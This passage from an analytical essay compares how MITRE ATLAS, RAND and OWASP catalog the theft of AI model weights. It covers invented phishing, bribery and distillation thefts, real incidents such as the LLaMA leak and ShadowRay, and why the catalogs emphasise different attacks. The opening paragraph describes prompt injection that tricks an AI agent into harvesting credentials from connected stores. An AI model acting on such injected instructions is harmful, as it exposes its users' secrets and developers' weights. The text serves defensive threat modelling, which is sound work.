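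Prompt injection is harder to match because of AI agents, which have become much more common since RAND's 2024 report. MITRE describes attackers who use a victim's agent to search its connected document stores, code repositories and email for passwords (AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, AML.T0098). The agent doesn't have to run any code for the attacker, because it only reads files it already has permission to read. If one of those files contains a login for a model registry, the attacker gets closer to the weights. RAND's "exploitation of exposed credentials" covers the use of that login, but a developer who followed RAND's list might not think to check what its own agents could be tricked into reading.

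### Three thefts, step by step

Three invented thefts from a frontier developer show how these differences affect a whole operation.

In the first case, an engineer enters a password on a fake login page. The thief logs in as the engineer, finds a forgotten checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) on an old storage server, and uploads it to a rented machine. In the second case, a researcher accepts a bribe, copies the weights using their own login, and carries them out on a drive. In the third case, a rival company rents thousands of accounts from a reseller, collects the model's answers, and trains an imitation.

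| Step | ATLAS | RAND | OWASP, Model Theft, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: learn who works there | Search Victim-Owned Websites | None | None |
| Phishing: get the password | Phishing | Social engineering | None |
| Phishing: log in as the engineer | Valid Accounts | Social engineering | Unauthorized access, in general terms |
| Phishing: find the checkpoint | Discover AI Artifacts | Additional (less secure) copies | None |
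| Phishing: upload the file | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | None | Exfiltration, in general terms |
| Bribery: recruit the researcher | None | Bribes and cooperation | None |
| Bribery: copy the weights | AI Artifact Collection | Bribes and cooperation | An employee leaks the model |
| Bribery: carry out the drive | None | Bribes and cooperation | An employee leaks the model |
| Distillation: rent accounts | AI Service Proxies | None | None |
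| Distillation: collect answers | Extract AI Model | Model distillation | Three examples |
| Distillation: train the imitation | Extract AI Model | Model distillation | Three examples |

ATLAS has an entry for every step of the phishing theft, but none for the weakness that made it so easy, a forgotten checkpoint. MITRE's *AI Artifact Collection* entry doesn't distinguish such a checkpoint from the closely guarded copy that serves customers. RAND lists that exact weakness. ATLAS would be more useful to an investigator reconstructing the theft, and RAND to a developer deciding what to fix.

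None of RAND's 38 vectors specifically covers the first step, researching the target, or the last, sending the file out over a network. RAND describes its vectors as a subset of a "cyber kill chain", the full series of actions in an attack, so it omits the research by design. The missing upload is more surprising, because RAND's definition of a vector includes removing the weights, and the size of the file makes this step slow.

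Ordinary precautions might not have stopped the phishing. RAND reports that a service for defeating multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, rents for $400 a month. OWASP's advice also has a gap, because the central inventory it recommends covers only models used in production and might omit a leftover checkpoint.

The largest gap in ATLAS is theft by the bribed researcher. Valid Accounts concerns the abuse of someone else's credentials, so it does not apply to a researcher using their own login. MITRE limits Exfiltration via Cyber Means to "traditional cyber means", which would not cover carrying out a drive in a pocket. Only the copying has an entry, and it looks like normal work because the researcher has permission to use the files. RAND argues that a developer can make this theft harder, because most uses of the weights do not require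 an employee to have read access to the entire file.

An attacker could also bribe someone who is not a researcher. Experts told RAND that certain people in operations or legal departments may have emergency "break glass" access, for example to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many other defences and some of the departments that hold it are not technically skilled.

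All three catalogs cover the central steps of the distillation campaign, and OWASP gives the most practical detail. Only ATLAS has an entry for the reseller. It also covers the use of anonymous or free cloud computing to develop an attack, which might help with the training.

RAND adds a variation that combines both routes. A thief who breaks into the developer's systems with an employee's compromised credentials could reset the counters that limit a customer's queries, then distill the model much faster without touching the weight file. ATLAS could describe this attack by combining Valid Accounts with Extract AI Model, but a team that relies on its own per-customer query counts would probably miss it.

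### What was taken in real cases

Real incidents are harder to code than invented ones, because public accounts often leave out how the attackers got in or what they copied.

The clearest loss of weights is the LLaMA leak. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on the forum 4chan. The leak required no break-in because Meta had already sent copies outside the company. Judging by its name, RAND's "organizationally approved access" is the closest vector. ATLAS has an entry for the outcome, Full AI Model Access, but no technique for someone who passes on weights they received with permission. OWASP's example of an employee who leaks a model is similar, except that the researchers who received LLaMA worked outside Meta.

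RAND's second case, the Mistral leak of early 2024, followed the same pattern. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked the model.

The ShadowRay intrusions were real break-ins to systems running Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs required no password, so anyone who could reach it could run commands. Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed that this was a flaw because it intended the software for trusted networks only. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed installations for months. They took passwords, access tokens and keys, and used the victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers could reach models on those machines, but that does not establish that they copied any, let alone a frontier model.

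ShadowRay fits RAND's vectors for flaws that are public but not fully patched and for vulnerabilities in machine-learning software. In ATLAS, it fits Exploit Public-Facing Application and Unsecured Credentials, and it comes close to OWASP's misconfigured infrastructure. A theft of weights by this method would therefore be easy to record in all three catalogs.

The best-known prosecution of an insider at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. US prosecutors said that in 2022 and 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account while secretly working with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them in its data centers, not model weights.

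According to prosecutors, Ding pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. This can get documents past a company's monitoring, but it would not have worked for weights, which can take up several terabytes. His case supports RAND's concern about insiders, but RAND covers only weights, and he took other material.

ATLAS contains a similar, older case from 2020, in which an outside researcher found that Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, had misconfigured its code repository so that anyone could register an account. According to MITRE, the repository held production credentials, copies of the company's applications and keys to storage containing 70,000 video samples. The misconfiguration corresponds to "incorrect configuration" in RAND's catalog and to the first example in OWASP's entry. In its account, MITRE warns that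 an intruder could have used the training data to make the model misclassify people, but it does not mention model theft.

| Case | What was taken or exposed | Weights taken? | Closest RAND vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | The model itself | Yes | Organizationally approved access |
| ShadowRay, reported in 2024 | Credentials and computing time | Not established | Reported but not fully patched vulnerabilities |
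| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and software | No | Bribes and cooperation |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | Code, credentials and access to training data | Not reported | Incorrect configuration |
| Distillation of Claude, 2026 | The model's answers | No | Model distillation |

The campaigns that Anthropic and Google disclosed in 2026 all involved model answers, not weight files. That is weak evidence about how often anyone copies weights, because a careful intruder may go unnoticed. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced state actors had never become public. Leaks on public forums are impossible to hide, which may be why they are the clearest known losses of weights.

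## Why the catalogs centre on different attacks

RAND gave its catalog its own structure because its goals "differed sufficiently" from those of ATT&CK and ATLAS. The different goals explain why the catalog has no tactics or techniques, but not why most of its entries concern break-ins and people, since RAND could have filled the same structure with ways to query a model.

At least five explanations are possible. MITRE may be leaving ordinary intrusion to ATT&CK, and many readers of ATLAS and the OWASP lists may have no weights to protect. The frameworks may reflect a tradition of research on attackers who send queries. RAND may have been considering a different harm and attacker, or may have accepted different evidence for its entries. These explanations overlap, and none accounts for the whole pattern.

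### ATLAS as a supplement to ATT&CK

According to MITRE (2023), AI opens existing systems to attacks "beyond those of traditional cyberattacks", and ATLAS exists to raise awareness of these new threats. Its tactics and techniques complement those in ATT&CK. Cunningham and Dotter likewise say that ordinary security models are still essential but miss some of the attack paths that AI introduces. Those paths include copying a model through its answers, but not logging in with a stolen password.

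If this division explains the contrast, ATLAS should describe query-based theft fully and file theft only briefly. Its entries fit this expectation well, with 80 words on Extract AI Model and one sentence on Exfiltration via Cyber Means.

The division goes back to ATLAS's predecessor, the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organizations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. The matrix used ATT&CK's tactics but narrowed their meaning. In ATT&CK, "persistence" means keeping a foothold in a corporate network, while in the matrix it means keeping one in the machine-learning part of that network. An early draft from MITRE ATLAS justifies the separate treatment on the grounds that ordinary vulnerabilities belong to particular software and hardware, while those of machine learning come from limitations in the algorithms themselves.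 By that reasoning, storing a weight file on a badly configured server creates an ordinary vulnerability.

MITRE has never applied the division strictly, though. The 2020 matrix already had one entry for copying a model's functionality through its inference API and another for taking models from insecure storage. MITRE had found that attackers could use conventional hacking, machine-learning techniques, or both.

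MITRE has also kept copying material from ATT&CK into ATLAS. In MITRE's published data, the tactics Privilege Escalation and Credential Access date from October 2023, and Command and Control dates from April 2024. Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, announced Secure AI, the project through which member companies have since expanded ATLAS. One of its stated aims was to align ATLAS with the current version of ATT&CK. MITRE would not need these copies if it wanted readers to learn about intrusion only from ATT&CK.

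This explanation fits OWASP less well. OWASP may say little about access control because its general list for web applications covers it. But a standing division of labour would not explain why OWASP dropped the misconfigured repository and the disgruntled employee from its examples in the 2025 edition, and a list of web application flaws is unlikely to cover the employee.

### Reading the two MITRE frameworks together

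MITRE's scope statement is grounds for a serious objection to comparing ATLAS with RAND's catalog. A defender who uses ATLAS as MITRE intends also uses ATT&CK, and the two together are mostly about intrusion. ATT&CK has more than twice as many techniques for company networks alone as ATLAS has in total. On this view, MITRE and RAND have the same emphasis, but MITRE divided its material between two lists while RAND used one.

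The objection is largely right about hacking. ATT&CK fills at least four of the 18 gaps that ATLAS leaves in RAND's catalog, and it has far more detail than RAND on what an intruder does inside a network. It also covers sending stolen files out of the network, a step that RAND doesn't list as a separate vector.

Neither framework clearly covers bribery or a spy who gets hired to steal the weights. This may be partly because of how MITRE gathers its material. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* names public threat intelligence and incident reports as the main source of ATT&CK, supplemented by published research on new techniques. MITRE would have no incident to record if an intelligence service placed an employee inside an AI developer and nobody found out.

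A developer who uses both frameworks also has to pick out the relevant techniques from about 300, most of which apply to any company with a network. RAND had already made that selection, and it added weaknesses that matter mainly to someone protecting weights, such as extra copies of the weights in less secure places.

When ATT&CK is included, the catalogs differ little on hacking. They still differ on the theft of weights by people and on which attacks a developer should worry about first.

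### Readers and contributors

Most organizations that use AI have no secret frontier weights to guard. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE guide to securing systems that contain AI, points out that new language models cost so much to train that most organizations will acquire one from somebody else. Organizations that download an open model hold its weights, but these aren't secret because anyone can download them.

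Much of the advice on AI security is for organizations that deploy AI. One example in the OWASP AI Exchange is a small travel agency with a human-resources chatbot. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2026) names prompt injection, data extraction and model poisoning as new kinds of attack on such organizations. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, suggests ATLAS to software teams that need a shared vocabulary for threats to their applications and agents.

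The companies that help MITRE write ATLAS are mostly users of AI too. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organizations for their part in Secure AI. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Others include the hospital company HCA Healthcare, the engineering company Siemens, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Microsoft is on the list, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not. The first attack scenarios the project prepared for defenders to rehearse included prompt injection against an organization's chatbot.

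RAND interviewed a very different group of 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government information-security specialists who worked on national security, and two specialized in insider threats. These people would probably name different dangers than a bank's security team would.

But readers without weights have little reason to fear distillation either. Suppose the travel agency's chatbot runs on Claude and someone uses it to train an imitation. Anthropic would bear most of the loss. The agency would lose what it pays for the extra queries, and OWASP has grouped theft with runaway costs since its 2025 edition. The makeup of the readership therefore helps explain why the frameworks give so little space to theft of any kind, though it is a weaker explanation of why their theft entries lean toward querying.

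ATLAS often treats a stolen model as something to practice attacks on. This may be partly because banks and security vendors train their own models, such as fraud filters and malware detectors, and a criminal has little other use for a copy of one.

### A field that studied queries

ATLAS owes much to adversarial machine learning, the academic study of how attackers can mislead or exploit models. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), which announced the matrix, dates academic warnings to 2004. Microsoft and MITRE took advice from researchers at the University of Toronto, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In an older description of ATLAS, MITRE lists "the state of the possible from academic research" among its foundations, along with real attacks and demonstrations.

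The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. It classes model extraction as a privacy attack, in which the attacker submits queries to learn about a model's architecture and parameters. Academics can study this kind of theft most easily, whereas no university would approve an experiment that involved bribing an engineer at an AI company. Tramèr and colleagues needed only cheap access to a commercial service, and other researchers could repeat their experiment.

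The frameworks' theft entries resemble the published attacks, as we would expect if the frameworks inherited their emphasis from this research. ATLAS gives similar aims for attackers, and OWASP includes the self-instruct method.

However, industry experience supported the same emphasis. Microsoft reported in 2020 that attackers who stole models used the copies to evade the originals, rather than wanting the models for themselves. They also combined machine-learning techniques with phishing and movement through the victim's network. The matrix's compilers therefore knew about conventional methods from the start, so academic habit alone can't explain why they gave those methods less attention.

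RAND's catalog is a bigger problem for this explanation. Its listed sources include ATLAS, an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, a risk framework from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and Microsoft's account of how machine learning fails. RAND used much of the same literature as the ML-security frameworks but still compiled a list dominated by break-ins and attacks that rely on people.

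Research on adversarial machine learning also covers attackers who do more than send queries as customers. Data poisoning, one of its main subjects, requires an attacker who can influence training. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) rates NIST's taxonomy as covering the whole AI life cycle, but gives ATLAS and OWASP only partial credit. These ratings deserve some caution because Cisco was promoting its own framework, which it gave full marks on all seven criteria. Still, they suggest that a catalog based on adversarial machine learning can cover more than attacks through the inference API.

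The lineage is a good explanation of why the frameworks describe querying so well. It says less about why they neglect the other route.

### Lost revenue or a dangerous model

If a hostile state might run a dangerous model, an exact copy is a much greater worry than an imitation. The likely thieves then include intelligence services, which have long experience of bribery and infiltration. A catalog written for that danger should therefore give more attention to direct theft and to insiders.

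RAND describes protecting intellectual property as the long-standing commercial motive for security and national security as a newer one. It sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It notes that discussions about commercial companies often omit these state operations. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Nevo (2025) and Dan Lahav, both researchers behind the catalog, say that developers need strong security so that attackers can't easily bypass the safety measures on their models.

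MITRE's 2023 fact sheet illustrates the danger with a different kind of attack. Criminals targeted a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, which led to losses of more than $77 million. To commit this fraud, they wanted the system to misidentify people and did not need to steal the model. OWASP's theft entries are also mostly about commercial harm.

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same five categories of attacker to the theft of the techniques and know-how behind frontier models, and identifies 44 attack vectors. The experts consulted for the report rated human intelligence threats, along with weaknesses in a developer's own staff and processes, as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs.

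The target explains part of that result, since people can leak know-how in a conversation at a conference but can't leak a file of several terabytes that way. RAND chose to focus its catalog on weights partly because they are easier to secure than training data, which often come from public sources, or a model's architecture, which many employees need to know. Because RAND had set out to protect a file, most of its entries were ways of reaching that file. MITRE started with a kind of system and asked what attackers could do to it, so its catalog covers theft alongside evasion, poisoning and many other attacks.

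Concern about hostile states doesn't always lead to a focus on direct theft. OWASP's 2023–24 entry named advanced persistent threats, many of which work for states, but described distillation in the most detail. In September 2026, three US security agencies treated distillation as a national security problem. If Anthropic is right that an imitation can acquire dangerous abilities from general reasoning data, distillation and direct theft are closer in potential harm than RAND's emphasis implies. RAND compiled its list in 2024, before any company had disclosed distillation campaigns on the scale of those against Claude.

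### What counts as evidence

The catalogs also differ in the evidence they require. MITRE limited the 2020 matrix to attacks already known to work. In an interview about the matrix, MITRE's Mikel Rodriguez argued that people who try to imagine every possible threat "never get anywhere". OWASP's ranking depends mainly on a vote. RAND searched for real cases, but it also accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them testified to real cases that had never become public.

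This last provision allows RAND to include secret state operations, which MITRE's approach would miss. But RAND needed it for only a few advanced vectors, so it can't account for much of the catalog.

The catalogs also accept different evidence, a less obvious difference that probably matters more. RAND accepted evidence from attacks on any digital system, whereas MITRE collects attacks on systems that use AI. RAND would therefore count a spy's bribery of a telephone company's engineer as a precedent, but ATLAS would not include it. ATLAS does accept a machine-learning attack that has only been demonstrated in a laboratory, and labels it Feasible. As a result, methods that academics can test on a model enter ATLAS easily, while old methods of espionage enter only once an AI company is known to have been a victim.

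### RAND's guide for AI systems in general

A second RAND catalog of attacks, *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), provides a test of these explanations. It is written for developers, security experts and policy professionals. It mentions cutting-edge models as a particular concern but covers AI systems of every type. If RAND's emphasis on break-ins came from the institute's general outlook, the same emphasis should appear in this guide.

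RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026), a chapter of the guide, lists six common attacks: input manipulation, data poisoning, model tampering, inversion, data extraction and model extraction. RAND took these categories from the Berryville Institute. The list does not include breaking in to copy a weight file. RAND's scoring rules treat an attack as difficult to carry out if it requires deep access, such as possession of the weights.

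RAND's *Model Extraction*, a page devoted to this attack, defines it as querying a model to train a clone, which the 2024 report calls distillation. In the page's example, an attacker collects thousands of question-and-answer pairs, far fewer than the millions in the campaigns against Claude. RAND rates the difficulty as low to moderate and the consequences as high, including lost revenue, damage to the owner's reputation and trouble attracting investors. Attackers can also use the clone to look for weaknesses before they approach the original. The page reads much like an ATLAS or OWASP entry, and it does not mention a hostile state running the model.

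RAND's guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, does call weights "core intellectual property" and recommend encryption and restricted access. Its full table lists 19 controls for weights, including guards, badges and surveillance. Sixteen cite both OWASP's 2023–24 Model Theft entry and the fifth entry of OWASP's machine-learning list. The other three are two integrity checks and a patching measure. The guide even repeats OWASP's odd advice to back up the weights as a protection against theft.

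OWASP's entries can therefore lead a reader to sensible defences against direct theft. The catalogs differ more in the attacks they describe than in the defences they recommend. This difference can still affect a developer's priorities, because RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by a weighted sum of the OWASP and Berryville threats each addresses. A threat that appears in neither source does not raise a control's rank.

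The RAND guide is evidence against division of labour as a complete explanation. It recommends ordinary security measures, such as patching servers and hiring guards, yet still treats querying a model as the standard way to steal it. The guide is less useful for separating the other explanations because it differs from RAND's 2024 report in several ways at once. It covers more kinds of system, borrows its categories from machine-learning research and puts more emphasis on commercial harm.

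Comparing three of RAND's publications narrows the possibilities somewhat.

| Publication | What it protects | Intended readers | Main emphasis on theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Weights of frontier models | Security teams at frontier developers, policymakers | Break-ins and people |
| Hodgson and colleagues, 2026 | AI systems of any type | Developers, security experts, policy professionals | Queries used to train a copy |
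| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | Know-how behind frontier models | Policymakers, AI developers, security practitioners | People and internal processes |

The range of systems each publication covers explains the difference in emphasis better than its intended readers do, since the two publications from 2026 name nearly the same professions as their readers yet emphasize different attacks. A guide to every kind of AI system has to concentrate on threats that most of them share, and anyone who offers a model to customers has to consider what those customers might learn from its answers. Few owners of a fraud filter or a travel chatbot need to plan for a foreign intelligence service, but a developer of frontier models does, and RAND wrote the other two reports for that situation.

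RAND continues to publish work of both kinds. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026) starts from the components of generative AI systems and identifies 31 classes of weakness, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. The general guide was also written with knowledge of RAND's earlier work on theft. Its *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* includes the 2024 report and describes it as an analysis of how to safeguard "high-value model weights".
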